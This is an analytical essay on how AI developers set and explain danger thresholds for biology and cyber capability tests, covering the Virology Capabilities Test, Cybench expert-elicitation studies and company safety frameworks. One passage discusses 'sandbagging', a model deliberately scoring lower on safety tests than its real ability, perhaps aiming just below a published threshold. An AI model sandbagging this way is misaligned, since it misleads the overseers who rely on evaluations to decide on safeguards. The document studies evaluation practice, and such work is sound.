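Anthropic has probably come closest to publishing the kind of number METR had in mind. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists thresholds for many of its biology tests. On one set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as a rule-out result and one above 80% as a rule-in result. Anthropic also set thresholds for a trial that measured how much its models helped people plan a biological attack.

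A score between 50% and 80% neither rules the danger in nor rules it out. The two numbers also don't give an indicator, which is the average score expected of a dangerous model. If Anthropic is right that a score below 50% rules out the danger, then most dangerous models would score above 50%, and so would the average one. But the average could be above or below 80%, because a rule-in score depends on how well harmless models do. In the earlier worked example, the rule-in score was 61.4, below the indicator of 70. On a weaker test, where harmless models did nearly as well as dangerous ones, the rule-in score would be above the indicator.

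Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets alert levels below them. The gap allows for improvement before the next round of testing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025, DeepMind said that revised versions might reach the critical level within months. Such an alert is partly a forecast. Suppose an early warning threshold of 54 is right for a model tested today, models gain two points a month on the test, and the next test is six months away. The alert level then has to be 42. An outsider checking such a level would need to know both the score the developer expects from a dangerous model and the rate of progress it assumes. Neither can be worked out from DeepMind's reports of whether a model has reached the alert level.

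xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains exact figures, but they measure something else. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. In the audit's terms, the first is a key control indicator. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would satisfy it by refusing 96% of the requests. A model that knew no biology at all could fail it. The figure therefore contains no estimate of what a dangerous model would be able to do.

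In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, specifically whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. This definition makes clear what the company wants to prevent and is a good starting point for an indicator, but it isn't a test score. G42's rule does use benchmark scores, but it only helps to show that a model is still below a threshold.

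Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses red lines for risks it considers intolerable and yellow lines as early warnings. When it applied the scheme to leading models in 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry, and it thought any stronger claim would need more detailed threat modelling. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used the wording "cannot rule out" about their own models. Such a finding reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities, and a developer can reach it without estimating what a model past the red line would score.

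### Results without an interpretation

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, reviewed OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he judged it better than the old one but "underspecified". In June 2025 he criticized the system cards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies published test results and conclusions about safety but usually did not explain how the results supported the conclusions, or what results would have led them to different conclusions.

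Stein-Perlman's example from OpenAI was o3. The model matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that expert-level scores seemed, if anything, to be evidence that o3 was dangerous, and that OpenAI didn't explain why they weren't. He did not claim to know that the model was dangerous.

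DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman objected that the results DeepMind shared came from multiple-choice tests, with no comparison to human performance and no explanation of what the scores implied. He acknowledged that Anthropic did list thresholds in its report on Claude 4, but said it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. The models had exceeded several of the thresholds.

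The Anthropic example matters most for indicators because it shows that developers need to explain what a threshold means as well as publish its value. If a model scores 83% against a threshold of 80%, readers need to know whether 80% was a cautious trigger for more testing or an estimate of what a dangerous model would score. Exceeding a cautious trigger is unsurprising, and the company can reasonably go on to other evidence, but if 80% was an estimate, the company needs to explain in detail why the score doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

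STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, addresses much of this complaint. It asks evaluators to state what capability a test measures and how that capability relates to a threat. They should also state whether the test can provide rule-in evidence, rule-out evidence or both, and which scores would count. When they interpret the results as a whole, they should describe what findings would have changed their conclusion. A company could do all of this and still choose a bad threshold, but readers would have the information they need to challenge it.

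OpenAI did not provide this information when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to internal tests and expert assessments, but gives no scores and no result that would have ruled the level out. The level is also hard to assess because its definition requires a model to find and exploit serious flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two people who saw the same test results could disagree about how many is "many". It may be unfair to expect a full explanation in an announcement made the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion, but a company that had fixed its indicative thresholds in advance could have published them on the same day.

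### What the law requires

Neither the European Code of Practice nor California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish an estimate of what a dangerous model would score. The Code comes closer because it asks for measurable risk tiers. But as Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories give their policies to the EU's AI Office, which may therefore see figures that the public doesn't.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. The policy builds on the company's Preparedness Framework and has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework on the grounds that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The law seems to have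 led OpenAI to define a tier for a related risk that it had chosen not to track.

California's law may also discourage precise numbers. A developer must publish its policy and faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to add safeguards at 70% is much easier to break than a promise to act "as appropriate", and anyone with the test results can see if the developer broke it. METR's kind of indicator carries less of this risk, because the developer isn't obliged to do anything when a model reaches it.

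### Reasons for withholding the numbers

OpenAI gives safety and intellectual property as its reasons for redacting results. The safety argument is strong for test questions but weak for thresholds, because knowing that a company would worry about a score of 80% on a laboratory quiz doesn't help anybody grow a virus. It might help an attacker pick the model most worth stealing, but companies already announce which models have reached High. Nuclear weapons may be an exception. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, so a government might have to keep both the test and its threshold secret.

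Another worry is that companies will game the thresholds. Secrecy doesn't stop a company from keeping its models just below a threshold, because the company already knows where it is, but it does stop outsiders from noticing that, say, four models in a row have scored a point below it. The more serious worry is that the models will game the tests. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. A model trained on text that included the threshold could aim just below it, but a model could also do badly on purpose without having the number. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper bound, and neither approach depends on secrecy.

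The best reason to hesitate before publishing an indicator is false precision. If a company published an indicator of 70, journalists and regulators might treat 69 as safe and 70 as dangerous. In the worked example, where the prior chance of a crossing was 20%, a model that scores 69 has an 82% chance of having crossed the threshold and one that scores 70 has an 85% chance, so the extra point barely changes the estimate. These figures also assume that the developer knows the average score of dangerous models, and no developer does.

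A company that is unsure of its estimate can publish the uncertainty along with it. "Probably about 70, but we would not be surprised by 50 or 90" is more useful than "70", because readers can see how much a score of 60 ought to reassure them. If the range covers every score a model might plausibly get, readers learn that they can infer little about the danger from the company's test. OpenAI's own rules make it harder to defend publishing no estimate, since the company tracks a risk closely only if it can find tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A company that believes it has such a test should be able to estimate, at least roughly, what score a model capable of the harm would get.

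There is also a commercial reason, since a company that publishes a demanding threshold alone may have to slow down while its rivals continue. OpenAI made this argument on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in training that September. OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and it suggests measuring models by perplexity alongside other evaluations.

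Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Calculating it takes little compute, and companies could all use the same texts, but it doesn't directly measure danger. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. The industry would also have to decide what perplexity corresponds to a model that developers can no longer monitor, presumably without having such a model to measure.

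## Human experts and bottleneck tasks as the yardstick

A developer can't test a dangerous model that doesn't exist yet, so the most common way to decide which test score corresponds to a capability threshold is to give the test to experts who already have the dangerous skill, such as virologists, and use their score.

The argument for doing this has four premises:

- Experts can do the dangerous thing.
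- The test measures what enables them to do it.
- A model that matches their score has the same ability.
- The model can pass that ability on to a novice.

If all four were true, the experts' score would be a good hazardous capability indicator. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good case for examining them because Epoch AI considers it substantially more informative about real biological risk than the other two public tests that companies report most often.

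### What virologists and models scored

The original VCT had 322 questions, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each one describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research to create the questions, and expert reviewers verified the answers. The questions had to test knowledge that competent lab work requires, and the answers had to be hard to find with a web search. SecureBio left out general molecular and cellular methods and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

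In the format SecureBio recommends, each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts who took this test and others like it had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had not seen before, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

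The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that helped develop the test. The model beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialties.

All-or-nothing scoring may make this gap look larger than it is. If a question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22.5%. At 87% per statement, the chance is 43%. Nine more percentage points of accuracy on single statements would therefore be enough to raise the experts' score to o3's. Epoch AI also notes that models score higher on the VCT when it uses ordinary multiple choice or open-ended answers.

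The newest figures are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's Beam model with twelve others that anyone can download. Reflection AI ran only the 107 questions that don't need images from a revised July 2026 version of VCT. It also ran three related tests for which SecureBio supplies expert scores. These tests cover lab work with dangerous human pathogens, routine molecular biology, and advanced research problems.

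| Test | Experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

GLM-5.2's 56.4% isn't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because the questions changed and Reflection AI dropped those with images. But it has clearly become common for models to beat the experts. On the human pathogen test, even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%, so all of them would be above a cut-off set at the experts' 31%.

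*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the original result, points out that public models had overtaken the virologists many months before the VCT could confirm it.

Models can outscore the experts on a test without saturating it. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described the VCT as saturated because models had exceeded the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. The 2026 scores are still well below the maximum, so the test can still distinguish between models even though the expert baseline no longer does.

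### Whether the score captures the experts' ability

Some experts can do dangerous things, but the virologists who took the VCT were specialists answering questions in their own sub-areas, and the baseline did not require any of them to have carried out the whole process. Someone who is good at growing cells may never have assembled a viral genome. A model that matches every specialist in that specialist's own area has a breadth that perhaps none of them has, so it might be more useful to an attacker than a single virologist with the same score.

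The test conditions, by contrast, can make an expert's score too low a yardstick. A virologist who scores 22% working alone for half an hour might solve most of the same problems in a week, with colleagues to consult and time to repeat the experiment. The virologist's capacity for dangerous work depends on what they can do in that week, so a model that only matches the half-hour score could still fall well short of it.

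In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed whether the biological evaluations of eight AI companies measure the right thing. Automated question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI was unimpressed by most of these tests. ProtocolQA, for example, tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, seemed to Epoch AI more like a science quiz. The VCT is better because it tests tacit knowledge (know-how that people find hard to put into words) that is relevant to making animal viruses.

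Epoch AI found that good scores were "highly ambiguous", while poor ones were a good sign that a model added little risk. It thought that models outscoring virologists on the VCT gave some special credibility to the idea that they could help amateur bioterrorists, but it remained sceptical of inferring uplift from questions in this format. The companies' tests did not cover manual skill at the bench, and they covered access to a well-equipped laboratory only marginally, if at all.

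Epoch AI did not think these gaps proved the sceptics right either. Expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a weapon, but that nobody could rule it out. It therefore considered Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

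AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from the same scores, presenting them as evidence that models were already lowering barriers to biological weapons. According to the Center for AI Safety, the VCT's developers argued that expert-level troubleshooting of highly dual-use methods should itself count as a highly dual-use technology. That argument supports controlling the ability whether or not it is enough to produce a weapon. Such control may be sensible policy, but the argument doesn't help estimate what a model past the danger threshold would score.

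### Equal scores with unequal abilities

In people, written knowledge and practical ability tend to go together because people acquire both in the laboratory. A virologist's quiz score is therefore evidence of many abilities the quiz doesn't test. Models learn largely from text, so the same score is weaker evidence of their other abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that models' abilities are uneven. The institute gave several kinds of task to people with PhDs or equivalent experience and recorded when a model first beat them.

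| Task | Experts' score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Written troubleshooting | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025, on two of the three |

By December 2025, the best models were up to 60% above the experts on the knowledge questions and almost 90% above them on written troubleshooting, which works out at a score of about 83% in biology. But models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. They could retrieve sequences perfectly when they had the database keys, but they failed at steps such as joining sequences in the correct order.

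A developer that used "expert level" as its danger threshold would have seen a model cross it in early 2024 on one of these tests and in mid-2025 on another. The level of ability that counts as expert depends on the test, so a different model reaches it first on each one.

### Passing the ability on

Even a model with a virologist's full knowledge has to convey it to someone who lacks it. Zhang and colleagues studied this using written tests. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though unlike the experts, they had ample time.

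The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Refusals probably don't explain much of this, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. It seems more likely that novices asked poor questions or didn't know which answers to trust. So a model's own score can overstate what a novice will achieve with it. The novices' scores may also overstate what they could do in a lab, because copying a model's answer into a form is easier than carrying it out.

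Reflection AI ran a small trial that was closer to the real task than written tests are. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, even though both models score far above the experts on all four written tests. The trial is weak evidence because it had no group working without a model, and because refusals may account for some of the zeros. In a separate test, Beam refused 62.9% of the most dangerous requests. Still, the trial suggests that a model can score twice as high as virologists on written tests and leave most novices with a useless plan.

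### Three kinds of assessment

A developer can use a test for more than comparing models with experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* divides current practice into relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments, which support different conclusions.

A relative assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already judged, as G42's rule does. If the new model is broadly weaker than a model they considered safe without safeguards, they can accept it without safeguards too. If it is about as capable as a model that certain safeguards made safe, the same safeguards should be enough. Evaluators don't need to know where the danger threshold lies, but any mistake they made about the older model carries over to the new one.

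Reflection AI's reasoning about Beam is looser. It rates the biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. This is a fair argument that one more release changes little, but it would be just as valid if all the comparable models were dangerous.

In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack. If the model can't supply it, the obstacle remains and the risk is low. Evaluators usually use expert scores to judge whether it can. The Frontier Model Forum suggests PhD-level performance as a "natural threshold for ruling out risk", so if a novice using the model scores well below that on key tasks, the obstacle probably remains. This compares experts with novices using the model, whereas the published VCT figures are for the model alone.

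For misuse by novices, a threat simulation is an uplift trial that covers a large part of the attack. If the model makes little difference, evaluators can conclude that the risk is low without assuming that they identified the right obstacles. If it makes a large difference, they can estimate the risk from the size of the effect. The Forum thinks it may be better for developers to run these studies periodically than for every release. It also suggests using them to find out what score on a bottleneck test corresponds to real help for novices, which would be close to a method for setting an indicator.

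### Why failure is better evidence than success

Suppose a novice can't grow a certain virus without help working out why cell cultures have died. A model that can't give this help doesn't enable the novice to grow the virus, however good it is at everything else. If the model can help, the novice may still be unable to obtain the DNA, keep the equipment sterile or tell whether the virus is there. Failing this task can therefore rule out the dangerous capability, but passing it isn't enough to show that the model has it.

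Passing a long list of necessary tasks is better evidence of a hazardous capability than passing one. But to establish the capability, the list would have to be complete, and the model would have to manage the tasks in combination. The plasmid results show that a model can do one step perfectly and still fail the whole task.

A model's failure at a task is reassuring only if the task is necessary for causing harm, and the error-finding in ProtocolQA is not. The Forum adds that attackers could combine two models with complementary strengths, or return to the same model later with better tools. A task that was necessary when experts drew up the list may later become unnecessary.

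Testing errors also matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of dangerous models fail a necessary task because the testers elicited them badly, and 80% of harmless models fail it because they lack the skill. A failure then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 16. If harmless models improve until only 10% of them fail, the task provides little evidence either way, because a failure only halves the odds and a pass raises them by about 6%.

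### A model that can't see the laboratory

The expert yardstick is harder to apply to a model that beats every virologist at written troubleshooting but can't see or touch an experiment. Its advice is excellent if somebody describes the problem correctly. An expert at the bench would notice cloudy liquid or misshapen cells, but a novice may not know that either is worth mentioning.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a project involves ten problems in a row and the novice describes each one well enough 60% of the time. Even if the model always gives the right advice, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If letting the model see the bench raised the figure to 90% per problem, the chance would be 35%. The model would get a perfect written score in both cases. A novice could retry after a failure, so the real chances would be higher, but the gap between the two cases could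 still be large.

Leading models were roughly in this position for about a year, after they surpassed the AI Security Institute's experts at written troubleshooting but before they did so at troubleshooting from images. Reflection AI's VCT scores don't show whether newer models are still in this position, because the company left out the 172 questions that require images.

A model that can interpret images still can't do physical lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models in which participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn bench technique better from a demonstration than from text.

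Whether the sightless model is dangerous therefore depends on who is using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's skills and resources to a ladder, with a model adding some of the missing rungs. A trained lab technician could do the visual and manual work that this model can't, but someone with no lab experience could not. The model's score would be the same for both users, so a developer has to decide which of them the threshold concerns before deriving an indicator from that score.

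### What the expert score is

The experts' score is probably not a lower bound for dangerous models. It is an average of 22.1%, and some of the virologists presumably scored less but can still do virology. The Forum acknowledges that its rule-out reasoning assumes novices well below expert ability wouldn't pose enough risk to matter. That assumption could be wrong if there are many such novices. If a model gave each of 1,000 attackers only a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%.

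The experts' score also seems a poor estimate of what a dangerous model would score, at least on written tests. Models have gained written knowledge faster than the other abilities a novice would need from them, so the first model to enable a novice will probably score far above the experts on these tests. The indicator on the VCT is therefore probably higher than the experts' 22%, but their results can't show whether it is 50% or 90%. On image-based tasks, where models overtook experts later, the experts' score may be less misleading.

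The experts' score is best used as an early warning threshold with an unknown miss rate. If a developer instead published the experts' 31% as its indicator for the human pathogen test, it would have to explain why the thirteen models in Reflection AI's comparison, all of which anyone can download, count as dangerous.

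## Expert judgement that turns benchmark scores into risk estimates

To estimate how much likelier a model makes an attack, researchers can describe what a hypothetical model can do and ask experts how likely an attack would be to succeed with its help. Comparing a model's score with an expert's score doesn't provide this estimate. The experts' estimates for several levels of ability form a curve that relates test results to risk. A developer can then decide the most risk it will accept and use the curve to find the test result at which a model would reach that risk.

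Experts can estimate risk from benchmark scores without having a dangerous model to test. Structured expert judgement is a set of formal procedures for collecting and combining such estimates, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

### From a tolerated risk to a test result

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning for AI developers, starting from the developer's risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set that tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

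The developer then builds a risk model, which breaks the path to harm into steps whose probabilities experts can estimate. The developer uses this model to turn its risk tolerance into the pair of thresholds that SaferAI looks for in its audit, one for a key risk indicator (KRI) and one for the safeguards. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third.

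For example, suppose a criminal group has a 25% chance of getting its malware to work without AI, and the developer will tolerate a chance of up to 35%. With no safeguards, the developer can release only models that raise the chance to 35% or less. If safeguards stop half of all groups from getting the model's help, the developer can release a model that raises the chance to 45% for the other half, because the average of 25% and 45% is 35%. According to Campos and colleagues, developers have few ways to limit the most consequential risks, so in practice the safeguards are often fixed and capability varies.

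The remaining problem is to find the test result that corresponds to 35% or 45%. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

### A pilot study of malware

Some of the same researchers at SaferAI tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets in, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. The pilot covered only the malware step, and experts were asked to assume that the group had already got in and had full use of the model. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

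The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Its developers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five puzzles relevant to malware, with fastest times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to succeed if it were the hardest one the model could solve.

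The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). For each puzzle, experts spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and writing down a first estimate with reasons. They then saw the other estimates in their group, discussed them for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and experts don't have to agree. The researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

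Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question, which left five people with estimates for all five puzzles. The experts worked in two groups, with three of the five in Group A and two in Group B. The averages below use these five people's published final estimates.

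| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. They concluded that models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

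Most of the spread comes from the two groups, who saw the same evidence about the model but disagreed about whether hacking puzzles are informative about crime. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy, because real malware development involves many interconnected problems. It also thought few criminals know how to use a model well.

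Discussion widened this disagreement. For the 244-minute puzzle, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two members started at 35% and 32% and both finished at 33%. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Each group looked more confident afterwards, but an expert's final answer probably depended partly on which group the organisers had put them in.

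The question was also ambiguous. Some experts asked whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Others pointed out that a puzzle can take a long time just because it is tedious. This may be why Group A gave a lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, even though the fastest team took three times as long on Unbreakable.

### Reading the curve backwards

Suppose a developer will tolerate a 40% increase in the expected harm from this kind of attack. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each step succeeds, times the damage from a successful attack. If a model helps only with the malware step, that step's chance of success can rise by 40%, from 25% to 35%, which is the ten-point rise in the example from Campos and colleagues.

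The five experts' estimates average 27% for the 7-minute puzzle and 36% for the 42-minute puzzle. A straight line between them reaches 35% at 38 minutes, so a model would reach the developer's limit when the hardest puzzle it can solve takes the fastest human team about 38 minutes. Fourteen puzzles have times of 32 minutes or less, so this is a Cybench score of roughly 35%, assuming the model solves all the easier puzzles and none of the harder ones.

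The same calculation for other limits, and for each group separately, gives very different answers.

| Tolerated chance of success | Group A | All five | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 123 minutes |
| 35% | 25 minutes | 38 minutes | 278 minutes |
| 45% | 161 minutes | 214 minutes | not reached |

For a limit of 35%, Group B's answer is eleven times Group A's. A developer that believed Group A would add safeguards at a score of 35% or lower, while one that believed Group B might wait until a model scored as high as 88%. A conventional 95% confidence interval around the average of all five experts is even wider, from 19 to 327 minutes, which is nearly the full range of the puzzles shown. This interval also treats the experts as independent, but they weren't, because they had discussed their answers.

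The 45% row applies if safeguards stop half of the criminal groups. Such safeguards raise the limit from 38 minutes to 214 in the pooled estimates. If Group B is right, no puzzle in the study is hard enough to show that a model has reached 45%, and the developer would need a different test.

The answer also depends on what else the model helps with. If it let criminals make 20% more attempts, the malware step could reach only 29% before expected harm rose by 40%. The limit on the pooled curve would then fall from 38 minutes to 15.

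The 38-minute result isn't quite an indicator in METR's sense, because the experts estimated the risk from a model with a given ability, not the score to expect from a dangerous model. Reading their curve backwards gives a number like the 57.5 in the earlier worked example, where the two score curves intersected, rather than the indicator of 70. Such a number is useful as a trigger for safeguards. To get an indicator, researchers would have to ask what a model could probably solve if it gave criminals a 35% chance of success.

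### Whole attack scenarios

Developers also need estimates for the rest of the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds risk models for nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

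For ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline without AI is ten criminal groups each making 200 attempts per year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected harm is $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and encrypting the files.

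The researchers considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks as possible key risk indicators. They wanted tests that models had not saturated, that other researchers trusted, and that measured abilities relevant to attacks. They also wanted fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most benchmarks did not meet these criteria, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. Only Cybench and BountyBench remained. BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for.

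Even these benchmarks fit some steps badly. The study uses Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this step and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either.

The small-company ransomware model has ten risk factors, and the researchers chose five tasks from each benchmark, so every expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between them, and a rationale. The experts went through this process twice, with a workshop in between. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

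These nine people gave estimates only for the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers got estimates by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the model's figures for implausible values. The researchers also had Claude estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare its answers with people's.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of total harm that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

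Claude's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If three factors were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times Claude's.

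The human experts didn't agree closely either, especially about quantities, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, so some hardly followed it. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline they had been shown. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

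In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of late 2025 increased total risk above the baseline. A model able to do every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimates imply that AI would make attackers less effective. One reason given in Claude's rationales is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Claude tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. At least part of the apparent reduction is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

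The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but argue that publishing them is still useful because other experts can point to the specific number they disagree with. That seems right for the ransomware model, where a critic can challenge a person's reasoning about a particular step. The argument is less convincing for the eight scenarios in which no human panel made the estimates.

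### Thresholds for the whole industry

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use this approach to derive minimum thresholds that could apply to every developer. They assessed candidate indicators against three of SaferAI's criteria: the test must be not yet saturated, validated by others, and relevant to the risk.

Cybench failed the first of these, because models were scoring about 93% by July 2026. If the pilot's curve is right, a criminal group with unrestricted access to such a model now has roughly a 40% to 65% chance of succeeding with its malware. But the curve can't distinguish between these models and any better ones, so experts would have to start again with a harder test.

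For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They propose stronger safeguards if a model completes the whole attack even once, using a fixed testing setup and up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). No model had done so before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

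Anterola and colleagues prefer this rule to a cut-off such as 5% because nobody has to defend a particular number. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement. The rule can also miss a real capability by chance, since a model that completes the attack 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of evaluations.

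Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm in dollars, using illustrative values they chose themselves rather than expert estimates. In their calculation, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. A model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion, almost entirely through phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Their reference point for unacceptable harm is $1 billion, so a threshold derived from it would fall at a much weaker model. They say their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, so it is based on a visible jump in ability rather than a tolerated level of risk.

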